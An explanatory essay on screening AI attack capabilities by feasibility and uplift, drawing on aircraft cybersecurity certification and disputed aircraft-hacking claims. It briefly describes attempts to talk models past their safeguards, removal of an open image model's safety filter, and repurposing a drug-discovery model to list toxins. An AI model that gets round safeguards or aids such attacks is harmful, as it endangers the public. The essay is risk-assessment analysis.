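# Deciding which AI-enabled attack capabilities to restrict: feasibility and uplift screens

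## What a feasibility and uplift screen decides

A feasibility and uplift screen is a procedure for deciding which of an AI model's attack capabilities to restrict. An attack capability is anything a model can do that would help a person deliberately cause harm, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program or correcting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. These capabilities usually have legitimate uses too. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) give the example of someone who asks a language model for the most effective ways to hack a network. The person may be a criminal or a security professional trying to find vulnerabilities before a criminal does, and the developer often lacks the context to tell which. Nearly every attempt to stop misuse therefore also hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A developer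 that restricted everything an attacker might find useful would remove much of a general-purpose model's value.

So someone has to choose. Developers make many of these choices themselves, under policies of their own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a dangerous capability, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Governments face the same kind of choice when they control exports or set conditions on a release. Whoever decides, the matter comes down to five questions:

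1. Could the attack work against the real target?
2. What could the attacker do without the model?
3. How much does the model add?
4. How severe is the harm if the attack succeeds?
5. Would a restriction prevent it?

Checking feasibility before uplift mainly saves effort, because evaluators don't need to measure a model's contribution to an attack that would fail at the target anyway.

### Whether the attack could work

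A feasibility screen checks whether an attack could succeed given the attacker's resources, the practical constraints and the real target's protections. Resources are the time, money, skill, information, equipment and access the attacker needs. Constraints are obstacles that remain whatever the attacker knows, such as scarce materials, a locked building, a human operator who can override the system, or an opportunity that lasts only a few minutes. The distinction is useful because a model that answers questions mostly supplies information and skill. It cannot supply fissile material, a barrier OpenAI mentioned in 2025 when it moved nuclear weapons out of the group of risks it tracks most closely.

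An AI capability can supply only one part of an attack, as an experiment that Anderljung and Hazell recount shows. In 2021 two researchers took a model built for drug discovery, reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules, and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The result is alarming, but someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and spread it before it could harm anyone.

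The sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to cause harm is its attack chain. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the chance of success for a whole chain as a product,

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a chain has three easy steps, each with a 90% chance, and a hard one with a 5% chance. The whole attack then succeeds about 3.6% of the time. A model that makes all three easy steps certain lifts the figure only to 5%. A model that lifts the hard step alone to 50% takes the attack to about 36%. The hard step is the bottleneck step, the one that most limits the chance of success, and a model's impressive performance on any other step says rather little about danger.

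Feasibility depends on the target as much as on the attacker. Certification, an authority's formal finding that a product meets required standards, can also serve as a screen if it tests whether an attack shown on a test system works on the certified product with all its surrounding protections in place. A demonstration can also mislead by showing only that an attack is possible. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) distinguish whether a system can do something malicious even once from how well, how reliably and how cheaply it does it. Criminals have little reason to use an expensive, unreliable model if the malware it finally produces is no better than what they already have.

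### What the attacker could do anyway

The baseline is what the same attacker could do without the model, using the tools, people and other models available at the time. A test without this baseline measures very little. Goldstein and Sastry discuss a 2023 exercise in which MIT students used a chatbot to get the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and instructions for making them. Policymakers and the press took notice, but nobody had checked whether the students would have done as well with a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbot added. Later studies that did make a comparison found more mixed results.

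Choosing the baseline takes judgement. For cyberattacks, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing a model with specialised software that searches for flaws automatically, a single expert using such software, or a large team using it. A model might outperform the software alone but fall well short of the team, so how reassuring the result is depends on which attackers we are worried about.

The measured uplift also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. Suppose a novice succeeds 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 10% of the time with the AI models already on the market, and 12% with a new one. The new model adds ten percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only two against today's. The ten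 points measure how much AI in general has raised the danger, and withholding the new model would prevent only two of them. A developer that looks only at the smaller figure could approve a long series of models that each add little to the last but together raise the danger substantially.

### Two meanings of "marginal"

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the model and what they achieve at the baseline. Writers often speak of "marginal" uplift or "marginal" risk, but "marginal" can mean either "additional" or "negligible", and the two are easy to confuse. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used the first meaning in its 2024 report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use outside the developer's control. It defined marginal risks as the additional risks that open weights introduce compared with closed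 models or other technologies, so a marginal risk in this sense can be very large.

From here on, marginal uplift means uplift too small to change who can carry out an attack or how much harm to expect. Meaningful uplift brings an attack within reach of new actors or substantially raises expected harm. These definitions don't specify where one ends and the other begins, and developers' policies have tended not to either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that sets its thresholds for mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks at "material uplift" beyond public tools, and objects that the policy never specifies how much uplift is material.

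### Why one measure of uplift is not enough

Part of the difficulty is that "how much does the model add?" has two reasonable answers. Absolute uplift is the number of extra successes. Relative uplift is the number of successes with the model divided by the number without it. In 100 attempts at each of two imaginary attacks, they come apart like this:

| | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
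|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult attack | 1 | 3 | 3 times | 2 more |
| Easy attack | 60 | 80 | 1.33 times | 20 more |

The model helps far more with the difficult attack by the relative measure, but it helps ten times as much with the easy one by the absolute measure.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the primary measure, for sensible enough reasons. People understand it easily, and because it has no units, it allows comparison between studies that score performance differently. It also draws attention to people who could do nothing before. If the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

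But the ratio works poorly when the baseline is zero or high. A rise from zero to one success in ten thousand gives the same infinite ratio as a rise from zero to certain success. A small trial also cannot establish that the baseline is zero. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. When the measure is a success rate, a high baseline limits the ratio because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might raise a safety concern, but an attack with a baseline above 20% can never reach it. The easy attack in the table could not exceed 1.67 with any model.

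What settles the comparison is severity. Anterola and colleagues define the expected harm of a type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. AI's contribution is this quantity with the model minus the same quantity without it. Return to the table and suppose that a successful difficult attack kills 1,000 people and a successful easy one kills 10. The model then adds 2,000 expected deaths through the difficult attack and 200 through the easy one. With equal numbers of attempts, the two contributions match when the difficult attack does ten times as much harm per success; below that, the easy attack is the greater worry.

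The formula also includes the number of people who attempt an attack, which a comparison of success rates misses. If a model leaves the success rate at 1% but makes the attack look so manageable that 1,000 people try it instead of 100, successes rise from one to ten. A trial that gave every participant the same task would find no uplift because it would measure only the success rate.

Severity also determines whether a harm is in scope, because many decision-makers consider only harms above a certain size. OpenAI's framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on frontier AI, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, covers harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than one billion dollars in damage. An attack that kills 200 people is catastrophic under California's law but falls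 below OpenAI's threshold, so two assessors could agree on every number and still disagree about whether to restrict the capability.

### Forms of restriction, and whether they would help

An access restriction is any limit on who may use a capability or for what. The forms run roughly from light to heavy:

- Refusals and filters. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, or runs software over requests and answers to catch forbidden ones. Everybody keeps access to the model.
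- Tighter limits for suspicious accounts, which meet refusals over a wider range of topics than other users do.
- Verified-user tiers, which open a capability only to people who have shown who they are or what they want it for.
- Access for a small group of testers whom the developer has picked.
- Withheld release, where nobody outside the company gets the model.

Developers often combine several of these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes plans for a model that, by the company's own assessment, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The general public would get Astra with refusals and filters, which would be stricter for higher-risk accounts. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and defenders would later get wider access through a programme called Daybreak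 Blue. OpenAI went further with the later GPT-6.1 Astra, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites as an example of a model the company is holding back until it can meet its safety standards.

A restriction is worth imposing only if it prevents harm, and it can fail in several ways. Attackers may get around it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers of protection to catch. Refusals, filters and account checks also depend on the developer keeping the model's parameters private. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

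Attackers may also switch to another model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that restrictions give defenders time but doubts that restricting a single model gives them much. Its main evidence is a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported in April 2026 that a second developer's model had scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, slightly above the 68.6% scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. How much this weakens the case for restriction depends on how defenders use the delay. A few weeks helps a lot if they repair the flaws in that time, but very little otherwise. Sometimes it works better to intervene outside AI. For toxic chemicals, Anderljung and Hazell think that measures such as having synthesis companies screen their orders probably matter more than limits on the model.

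### Two ways to get it wrong

A decision-maker can make the mistake of restricting a harmless capability or of clearing a dangerous one. Unnecessary restrictions burden legitimate users, and even justified ones do so to some extent, because safeguards also catch legitimate requests. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can slow, pause or stop honest work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to it. Clearing a dangerous capability harms the victims of attacks, and testing tends to encourage this mistake. Goldstein and Sastry point out that when testers fail to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, a better prompt, an extra tool or permission to retry might have produced it. They suggest a safety margin of the kind engineers use for critical systems, in which a model is treated as having reached the danger threshold if it is close enough that later improvements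 could take it there. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm, and that researchers should plan their studies accordingly, with enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. They add that a study which finds no significant difference has not thereby shown safety; the researchers must also show that any effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance. This seems right for catastrophic harms. It is less obviously right for lesser ones, and a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let C be the cost of a restriction to legitimate users, L the harm if the capability is dangerous and stays open, p the probability that it is dangerous, and e the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent. Restricting is worthwhile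 when

p × e × L > C.

If the potential harm from a capability is 20 times the loss from restricting it, and the restriction works perfectly, a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify the restriction. If the restriction prevents only a quarter of the harm, the chance must exceed 20%. A restriction is easy to justify when the harm is vast and the safeguard effective, but much harder when attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

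Whether a decision can be reversed also matters. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had slowed Astra's development because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did have them. If the further tests had shown that it didn't, OpenAI would have lost some weeks and could then have released the model as usual. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back if it later finds them dangerous.

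Regulators of products such as aircraft and payment cards faced this problem well before AI. An authority that certifies a product against deliberate attack cannot demand protection from every imaginable attack, so it needs a method for judging how much effort an attack takes and whether it works on the product people actually use. A decision about an AI capability requires the same kind of method.

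## How aircraft certification rates deliberate attacks

An airline cannot fly a new type of airliner until an aviation authority has approved its design. Until 2020 the certification rules of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, dealt mainly with safety and reliability. Manufacturers kept the systems that control an aircraft separate from everything else on board, so an attacker had no obvious way in. Blecken, Hintze and God explain why this separation became impractical in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*. Airlines wanted connected equipment, such as business-class seats that send data about the condition of their motors, and every connection gives an attacker another possible route.

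Airworthiness security means protecting an aircraft's fitness to fly from attacks through its electronics. Regulators call such an attack an "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". The term includes malware but excludes physical attacks such as signal jamming.

### What a manufacturer must show

EASA's 2020 rule, CS-25.1319, requires manufacturers and their suppliers to identify, assess and reduce security risks to large aeroplanes. Before then, authorities set special conditions for particular types, such as the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787.

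The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still sets cybersecurity conditions design by design. In August 2024 it proposed a general rule for aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds, according to FLYING's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft*. The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, published *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). On 1 June 2026 the FAA added conditions for a Honeywell project on the Boeing 757-200 whose new network layout could let outside networks reach more of the aircraft, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026).

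EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) is the fullest free account of the assessment. It describes one way to meet the rules, and a manufacturer may propose another. By the end, the manufacturer must be able to show either that the aircraft's systems have no identifiable vulnerabilities or that nobody can exploit the remaining ones to create an unacceptable hazard. An approved aircraft can therefore still have a known flaw. The assessment is a feasibility screen because the decision depends on whether an attack could cause harm on the real product.

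In a hypothetical assessment, an airliner's passenger Wi-Fi shares a computer with a cockpit display, and the manufacturer wants to know whether a passenger could put false readings on that display.

1. **Security environment.** The manufacturer states what it assumes about people and organisations outside the design. Here it assumes that passengers bring their own devices and have hours to use them, and that the airline vets its mechanics and locks the equipment bay.
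2. **Assets.** It lists what needs protection: the display, the shared computer and the data that pass between them.
3. **Attack paths.** One path runs from a passenger's device through the cabin network and the shared computer to the display. Another starts at a maintenance socket inside the locked bay.
4. **Safety consequences.** False readings could mislead the crew and cut the safety margin sharply, though other instruments make a crash unlikely. The manufacturer classes this effect as hazardous, one level below catastrophic.
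5. **Level of threat, given existing protections.** The first design has nothing to stop a message from the cabin reaching the display. An attacker needs only to work out what message to send.
6. **Acceptability.** The manufacturer combines the severity of the effect with the difficulty of the attack and finds the risk unacceptable. It adds a software filter that rejects messages from the cabin, checks that the filter works, and evaluates the risk again.

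The manufacturer repeats the last step until every remaining risk is acceptable. It checks protections through analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests, and where necessary has testers attack the system as an adversary would. In the US, the manufacturer also builds a prototype with all systems in place, and the FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results.

The equipment used in a security test may differ from the approved product. When EASA consulted on its rules, the FAA suggested that every security test offered as evidence should use "conformed equipment", which matches a controlled and documented configuration. EASA replied in its *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020) that such equipment is not always available for security tests and that the matter would be better settled in industry standards.

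### How severity and difficulty combine

EUROCAE, a European body, and RTCA, its US counterpart, publish those standards in matching pairs. ED-202A (DO-326A in the US) sets out the process, ED-203A (DO-356A) supplies the methods, and ED-204 (DO-355) covers aircraft already in service. Blecken and colleagues list a revised ED-204A among the texts EASA accepts.

EASA describes risk as a combination of how severe an attack's effect is and how difficult the attack is. An attack with a grave effect has to be very difficult for EASA to accept the risk, while an easy attack may be tolerable if it causes only a nuisance. The acceptable level of risk also depends on the type of aircraft, and EASA notes that an attack with a "major" effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

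The exact threshold is harder to find. During the consultation, Rolls-Royce asked EASA what units the threshold used and whether to convert cyber risks into hazardous events per flying hour. Engineers usually express accident risk in that unit, with a limit that can be as low as one in a billion. EASA referred the company to a table in ED-203A, a document people have to buy.

Rolls-Royce had reason to doubt that the conversion would work. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a part that fails at random. But an attacker chooses when to strike and can repeat a method that works, so past flying hours are of little use in predicting the next attack. Protections against accidents may also fail against deliberate attacks. *Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025), from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, gives the example of a checksum, a short code used to detect whether a message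 has changed in transit. It catches accidental errors well, but an attacker who alters the message can alter the checksum to match.

Assessors have to judge what an attack demands of the attacker, instead of using a failure rate. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) divides attackers' capabilities into knowledge, material, access and position. Knowledge and material are roughly the attacker's means, and access and position are roughly the opportunity. The passenger in the invented case has plenty of opportunity during hours in a seat on board, but may lack the means because few passengers understand the display's messages. A mechanic may have both, so assessors need to state the assumption about vetting and locks.

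Severity also decides how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce. DO-356A has four security assurance levels, from 0 to 3, and Torens, in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*, sets them beside the certification plans in DO-326A:

| Severity of effect | Assurance level | Plans recommended | Of these, with independence | Plans left to negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
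| Catastrophic or hazardous | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Major | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Minor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manufacturer and the authority agree case by case on whether the authority needs to see the plans left to negotiation. The cockpit filter guards against a hazardous effect, so it falls under level 3.

ICAO publishes a simpler scoring method that we can use to put numbers on the case. It is meant for aviation risk management in general, and ICAO advises readers to consider first whether an accepted method already exists, as it does for aircraft certification. The scores below therefore illustrate the reasoning and do not reproduce ED-203A. ICAO multiplies three ratings:

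residual risk = likelihood × impact × vulnerability.

Likelihood and impact each run from 1 to 5. Likelihood reflects the attacker's capability and intent, without accounting for protections. A hazardous effect has an impact of 4. Vulnerability runs from 0.2, where effective protections are in widespread use, to 1, where there are none. Suppose the manufacturer accepts scores up to 5, the top of ICAO's lowest band, and considers a third design in which a one-way link physically prevents data from travelling from the cabin to the cockpit.

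| Protection | Vulnerability | Score if likelihood is 2 | Score if likelihood is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 8.0, unacceptable | 16.0, unacceptable |
| Software filter | 0.6 | 4.8, acceptable | 9.6, unacceptable |
| One-way link | 0.2 | 1.6, acceptable | 3.2, acceptable |

An ICAO likelihood rating of 2 means there is some evidence of intent, but attackers don't seem to have a method developed enough to succeed. At that rating, the filter is sufficient. A rating of 4 means the attack is clearly plausible, with fairly recent examples or signs that someone is preparing one, and the same filter on the same aircraft is no longer sufficient. The one-way link is sufficient at both ratings.

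Multiplying the ratings can give very different attacks the same score. With no protection, a catastrophic attack that nobody can yet carry out scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, and so does a trivial attack that happens often. Few people would find these equally worrying, especially if a new tool might soon supply the missing capability. An authority can avoid the problem by setting a separate limit on the threat for each level of severity.

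### Security after approval

Approval depends on an estimate of the attacker, so it can become outdated even if the aircraft doesn't change. EASA therefore expects manufacturers to write instructions for keeping the protections effective in service, such as procedures for managing encryption keys and auditing security. It also expects them to assess new threats that the original assessment did not cover and, if one is unacceptable, to promptly tell operators and the authority how to reduce it.

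In the US, airlines must run a network security programme for aircraft that need security action under special conditions. They check that the programme is working, look for new threats and include their findings on threats in an annual security assessment. The FAA oversees the programmes and separately analyses reports of safety problems. GAO found that three of these reports concerned cyber issues and that, according to FAA officials, none involved a deliberate attack. It also noted that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems used to control, monitor and operate an aircraft. These findings are encouraging, but some attacks may have gone unreported because they are hard to recognise.

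Authorities can order changes to aircraft already in service, though in one case it took 13 months to require even a physical lock. In January 2025 Canada's aviation authority issued a directive to correct an unsafe condition on certain Bombardier aeroplanes. The FAA sent a directive to owners and operators, then adopted a final rule on 17 February 2026 that requires locking features on network interfaces to keep out unauthorised users, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

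### From aircraft to AI models

A manufacturer can carry out this assessment because it knows what it is defending. The design is fixed and has a clear boundary, and the industry has agreed on a list of consequences from "no effect" to "catastrophic". The manufacturer also has a strong reason to do the work properly, since the FAA will not certify an aircraft until the applicant has reduced the risks to the agency's satisfaction.

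A general-purpose AI model lacks most of this. The same skill at finding software flaws might help someone attack an aircraft, a hospital or a bank, each with different protections and consequences. Nobody can list every attack path when the set of targets is open-ended. The FAA worried that EASA's single guidance document would be inadequate for some products and excessive for others, even though it covers only aircraft and their parts. A single threshold for "cyber capability" has the same weakness on a much larger scale.

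The boundary causes problems even within aviation. GAO's second *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) report, from September, covers the radio signals and text messages that pass between aircraft and the ground. GAO found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not completed its risk assessments. It warned that someone could send fraudulent messages cancelling a flight's clearance, which might cause delays or safety problems. An attacker could do this without breaking into the certified systems on board. An AI developer that relied on aircraft certificates to decide that a capability needs no restriction would overlook this kind of attack.

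The method is more useful if the assessor starts from a target. An authority could pick products whose failure would be catastrophic and assess each one twice, first with the attacker at the baseline and then with the same attacker using the model. Certification normally assesses only whether the final risk is acceptable, but this comparison would also show whether the model's uplift changes that result. In the table, a model that raises likelihood from 2 to 4 makes the aircraft with the filter unsafe to approve but leaves the one with the one-way link acceptable. The case for restricting the model is much stronger if many aircraft in service depend on filters.

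The date of the baseline matters here too. A certificate may be out of date because attackers have improved since the authority granted it, even if the latest model has added almost nothing to their capabilities.

An AI developer could not do this work alone, because it would need to know how the products are protected. The public edition of ICAO's guidance contains the scoring tables, but ICAO keeps its assessments of actual threats in a restricted edition for governments, industry and other aviation stakeholders. This is reasonable, since a list of weak points would also help attackers. Manufacturers or regulators would therefore need a way to test a model against their own assessments.

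Improvements in AI affect existing certificates as well as new ones. A false cockpit reading is still just as severe, but the knowledge needed to produce one may become easier to get. Protections that depend on the attacker's ignorance weaken first, while one-way data links and measures that require the attacker to have physical access should weaken less.

AMC 20-42 does not mention AI, but the duty to assess unforeseen threats is broad enough to include attackers who use AI. ICAO tells organisations to monitor changes in attackers' intentions and capabilities, and to repeat an assessment when threats evolve. But its likelihood ratings rely heavily on past attacks and evidence of planning, which may appear only after a new model has made the attack practical. Manufacturers would do better to reassess when a markedly more capable model is released than to wait for an incident.

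One AI model could weaken the assumptions behind many aircraft certificates at once. Each manufacturer would then need time to find the affected protections, design better ones and get them approved. Temporarily restricting access to the model could provide some of that time, provided the developer tells manufacturers what the model can do.

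## Aircraft hacking claims tested against certified equipment

Security researchers who suspect a flaw in an airliner can rarely test it on a real one, because they don't own an aircraft and attacking one in service would be dangerous and illegal. They work instead with simulators, second-hand parts and whatever software they can get. The manufacturer and the regulator then judge whether the result applies to the certified product. In two public disputes, in 2013 and 2019, the authorities decided that the results did not apply.

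### The flight-management system on a simulator

In April 2013 Hugo Teso, a qualified commercial pilot and security researcher at the German consultancy n.runs, told a conference in Amsterdam that he could take over an aircraft's flight-management system with an Android app. This system automates navigation, flight planning and path prediction. His demonstration used a virtual aircraft. Aviation Today reported that he claimed a hacker could alter the flight plan and in effect control where the aircraft went.

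The FAA rejected the claim, saying that the technique "does not work on certified flight hardware" and could neither take control of the autopilot through the flight-management system nor stop a pilot from overriding the autopilot. EASA agreed that the attack would fail on a real commercial flight. Both EASA and Honeywell, which made the system, distinguished training software from the software embedded in aircraft. Dark Reading's *FAA Dismisses Android App Airplane Takeover* reported this distinction as the common response from regulators and avionics manufacturers.

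Accounts of Teso's equipment differ. According to a press report, *Researcher* (2013), he found a Honeywell flight-management system on eBay, and some of his simulation tools came from vendors who used actual aircraft code. But l33tdawg (2013) wrote in *FAA strongly denies alleged smartphone airplane hack can work on real planes*, a post on the conference organiser's news site, that Teso used no actual flight computers and claimed to emulate them effectively. If the simulator ran the same code as the aircraft, his result deserved more attention than the phrase "training software" suggests.

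SecurityWeek's *FAA Dismisses ‘PlaneSploit’ Creator’s Claims* reported that the FAA had access to Teso's complete process, which he had not published. But the FAA's public statement gave only its conclusion, without the tests behind it.

An attack can fail on certified hardware for different reasons. The flaw may have existed only in the training version, in which case an attacker would have to start again. Or the aircraft may have had the same flaw, but an extra protection stopped the attack. The attacker would then know where to look and would have one more obstacle to overcome. AVweb read the FAA as rejecting only Teso's "exact technique" and thought questions remained.

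The pilot's ability to override the autopilot is a separate argument, and in some ways a better one, because it doesn't depend on the details of the software, though it does depend on the crew noticing the problem and responding well. *A View from the Cockpit* reports on simulator sessions in which 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 faced attacks on three other safety systems: collision avoidance, ground-proximity warning and instrument landing. It found that all three attacks had significant effects. A pilot who can take over may prevent a crash but still have to abandon a landing.

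### The dispute over the Boeing 787

In September 2018 Ruben Santamarta, of the security firm IOActive, found part of the software for the Boeing 787's onboard network on a Boeing server that anyone on the internet could read. He studied a crew-information and maintenance system that sits between the passenger-facing network and the one that carries flight-critical data. IOActive (2019) published the flaws he found and argued that an attacker could plausibly use them to reach the avionics network. The firm said it had not tested this on an aircraft, because it had no safe access to a 787 or to a laboratory copy of its systems.

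Boeing and Honeywell, which had developed the software, examined the findings between May and July 2019. They agreed with IOActive on more than the headlines suggested:

| | IOActive | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code contain the flaws? | Yes | Yes, and Honeywell agreed |
| Can an attacker exploit them? | Plausibly, but an aircraft test would have to confirm it | No, because other defences prevent it |
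| What is the evidence? | Analysis of the leaked software | Tests in laboratories and on an aircraft |
| What can outsiders check? | The published analysis | Only the stated conclusion |

Boeing had a better kind of evidence than IOActive because it could test the whole aircraft, and a laboratory test on one component cannot show what the rest of the aircraft would do. ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019) quotes Boeing's statement that IOActive had reviewed only one part of the network with "rudimentary tools".

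But Boeing did not give IOActive enough information to check the result. It did not say which version of the software it had tested, though IOActive asked several times. It also withheld its test methods and the details of its protections, and declined IOActive's offer to help reproduce the flaws. IOActive could not find the protections in the version it had, and Boeing would not say whether it had added them later.

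The software version may explain part of the disagreement. Boeing engineers told The Register (*WTF is Boeing on?*) that the server had held work in progress and that they had since fixed the bugs. They said the attack would fail even with the bugs present, and that Boeing had confirmed this in the laboratory and then on a 787. If the leaked software was unfinished, IOActive's test system differed from the certified product, as Teso's simulator may have. Nobody outside Boeing could verify this without the version number.

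The two sides also used "exploitable" differently. In his conference talk, as The Register reported, Santamarta said he had confirmed the flaws but had not confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. In Dark Reading's *Boeing 787 On-Board Network Vulnerable to Remote Hacking, Researcher Says* (2019), he said an attacker could exploit them, but he didn't know what would be possible afterwards. Taking over one component and affecting the flight are different steps in the attack chain. Boeing publicly denied that the scenarios could affect any critical system, which leaves open how far an attacker could get before the defences stopped them.

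The FAA said that it had worked with Boeing and the Department of Homeland Security and was "satisfied with the assessment of the issue". It does not disclose how manufacturers protect their aircraft, for security and commercial reasons. Its agreement would be stronger evidence if we knew that it had tested the aircraft itself. *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things* (Santamarta, 2022) quotes a 2020 study in which FAA officials said that inspectors usually did not search system schematics for security problems but relied on the applicant to identify them, explain the solutions and present the test results. GAO also found in 2020 that the FAA had not yet done a risk assessment of avionics cybersecurity. The FAA may have done more than usual for the 787, but its statement doesn't show that it reached its view independently.

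Santamarta's main complaint in 2022 was that no technical discussions took place after he signed the confidentiality agreement Boeing required for them. The agreement then limited what he could say in his own defence. If his research was wrong, he wanted someone to explain why. He had a reasonable claim to be taken seriously, because in 2018 he had investigated whether hacked satellite antennas could endanger aircraft and publicly concluded that the industry had dealt with the danger well.

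He also described flaws he had later found in a certified, safety-critical Collins avionics component. These flaws don't show that the 787 attack would have worked, because Boeing's argument rested on other defences in the network. In *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, Schneier (2019) wrote that he would bet money on Boeing being wrong, but he had no test results either.

Testing a real aircraft does not settle a dispute over whether it can be hacked if the results stay secret. IOActive recounts that in 2016 a team led by the Department of Homeland Security remotely broke into systems on a parked Boeing 757 within 48 hours of getting access to the aircraft. Boeing said the test had revealed no cyber vulnerabilities in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft. The technical details were still classified in 2019, so outsiders could not tell which of the two conflicting accounts was correct.

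IOActive asked for a capable third party to check whether the 787's protections worked, which seems the right remedy. An independent laboratory could examine the aircraft confidentially and publish the software version, the scope of the test and the general reason the attack failed, without giving attackers details of the defences.

### How much a failed attack rules out

The FAA's response to Teso and Boeing's response to Santamarta support the conclusion that the specific attack each demonstrated fails on the certified product, but not that every variant would fail. A variant might use the same flaw in another way, or combine it with a second flaw that defeats the protection.

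How reassuring a denial should be depends on how hard the testers looked and whether they would have reported a success. Suppose an outsider begins with a 20% credence that some variant works on the certified product. If no variant works, the manufacturer will certainly deny the danger. If one does, the chance of a denial depends on the test. These figures are invented:

| Test behind the denial | Chance of a denial if some variant works | Outsider's credence after the denial |
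|---|---|---|
| Testers try only the published technique and report honestly | 70% | 15% |
| Testers search widely, would find a working variant nine times in ten, and report honestly | 10% | 2% |
| Testers search just as widely but would hide half of their bad results | 55% | 12% |

The wide search is very informative if the testers are honest. If they would hide half of their bad results, the search reassures an outsider only slightly more than an honest test of a single technique. Boeing may have searched widely and reported everything, but an outsider who sees only its denial cannot tell which row applies.

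The party with the best evidence about whether an aircraft can be hacked often has an interest in the answer. Manufacturers have aircraft to sell, and regulators have already approved the designs. Researchers also have an interest, because frightening results bring attention to them and their firms. IOActive published the limitations of its work, which made its claims easier to judge, and Boeing could have published more about the limitations of its own claims.

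### The collision-avoidance system: from failed attempts to a working attack

Even a thorough and honest test can become outdated. TCAS II is an airliner system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory telling the crew to climb or descend. According to *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024), researchers had long suggested that an attacker might deceive the system by radio, but every attempt had failed. An assessor who relied on those failures could have concluded that the attack was impractical.

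Longo and colleagues then showed, using commercially available equipment against a certified aircraft test system, that an attacker could create false aircraft on a collision course from up to 4.2 kilometres away. This result is much harder to dismiss than Teso's because critics can't object that the equipment was a training simulator.

On 21 January 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025), an advisory confirming that two flaws in the system can be exploited in a laboratory. An attacker can use one to put false aircraft on the cockpit display and trigger unwanted resolution advisories, and CISA knew of no mitigation for it. An attacker can use the other to switch resolution advisories off, but airlines can remove this flaw by upgrading their equipment.

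CISA judged that attacks outside the laboratory were unlikely because they required "very specific conditions", and it knew of no public exploitation. This judgement concerns operational likelihood and is compatible with everything Longo and colleagues showed. An attacker still has to get the equipment close enough to an aircraft at the right moment.

The judgement would be more useful if CISA had listed the conditions, because an assessor could then check whether they still hold. CISA also described both flaws as having high attack complexity, but it scored the one that switches advisories off as low complexity, so assessors may need to judge the two flaws separately.

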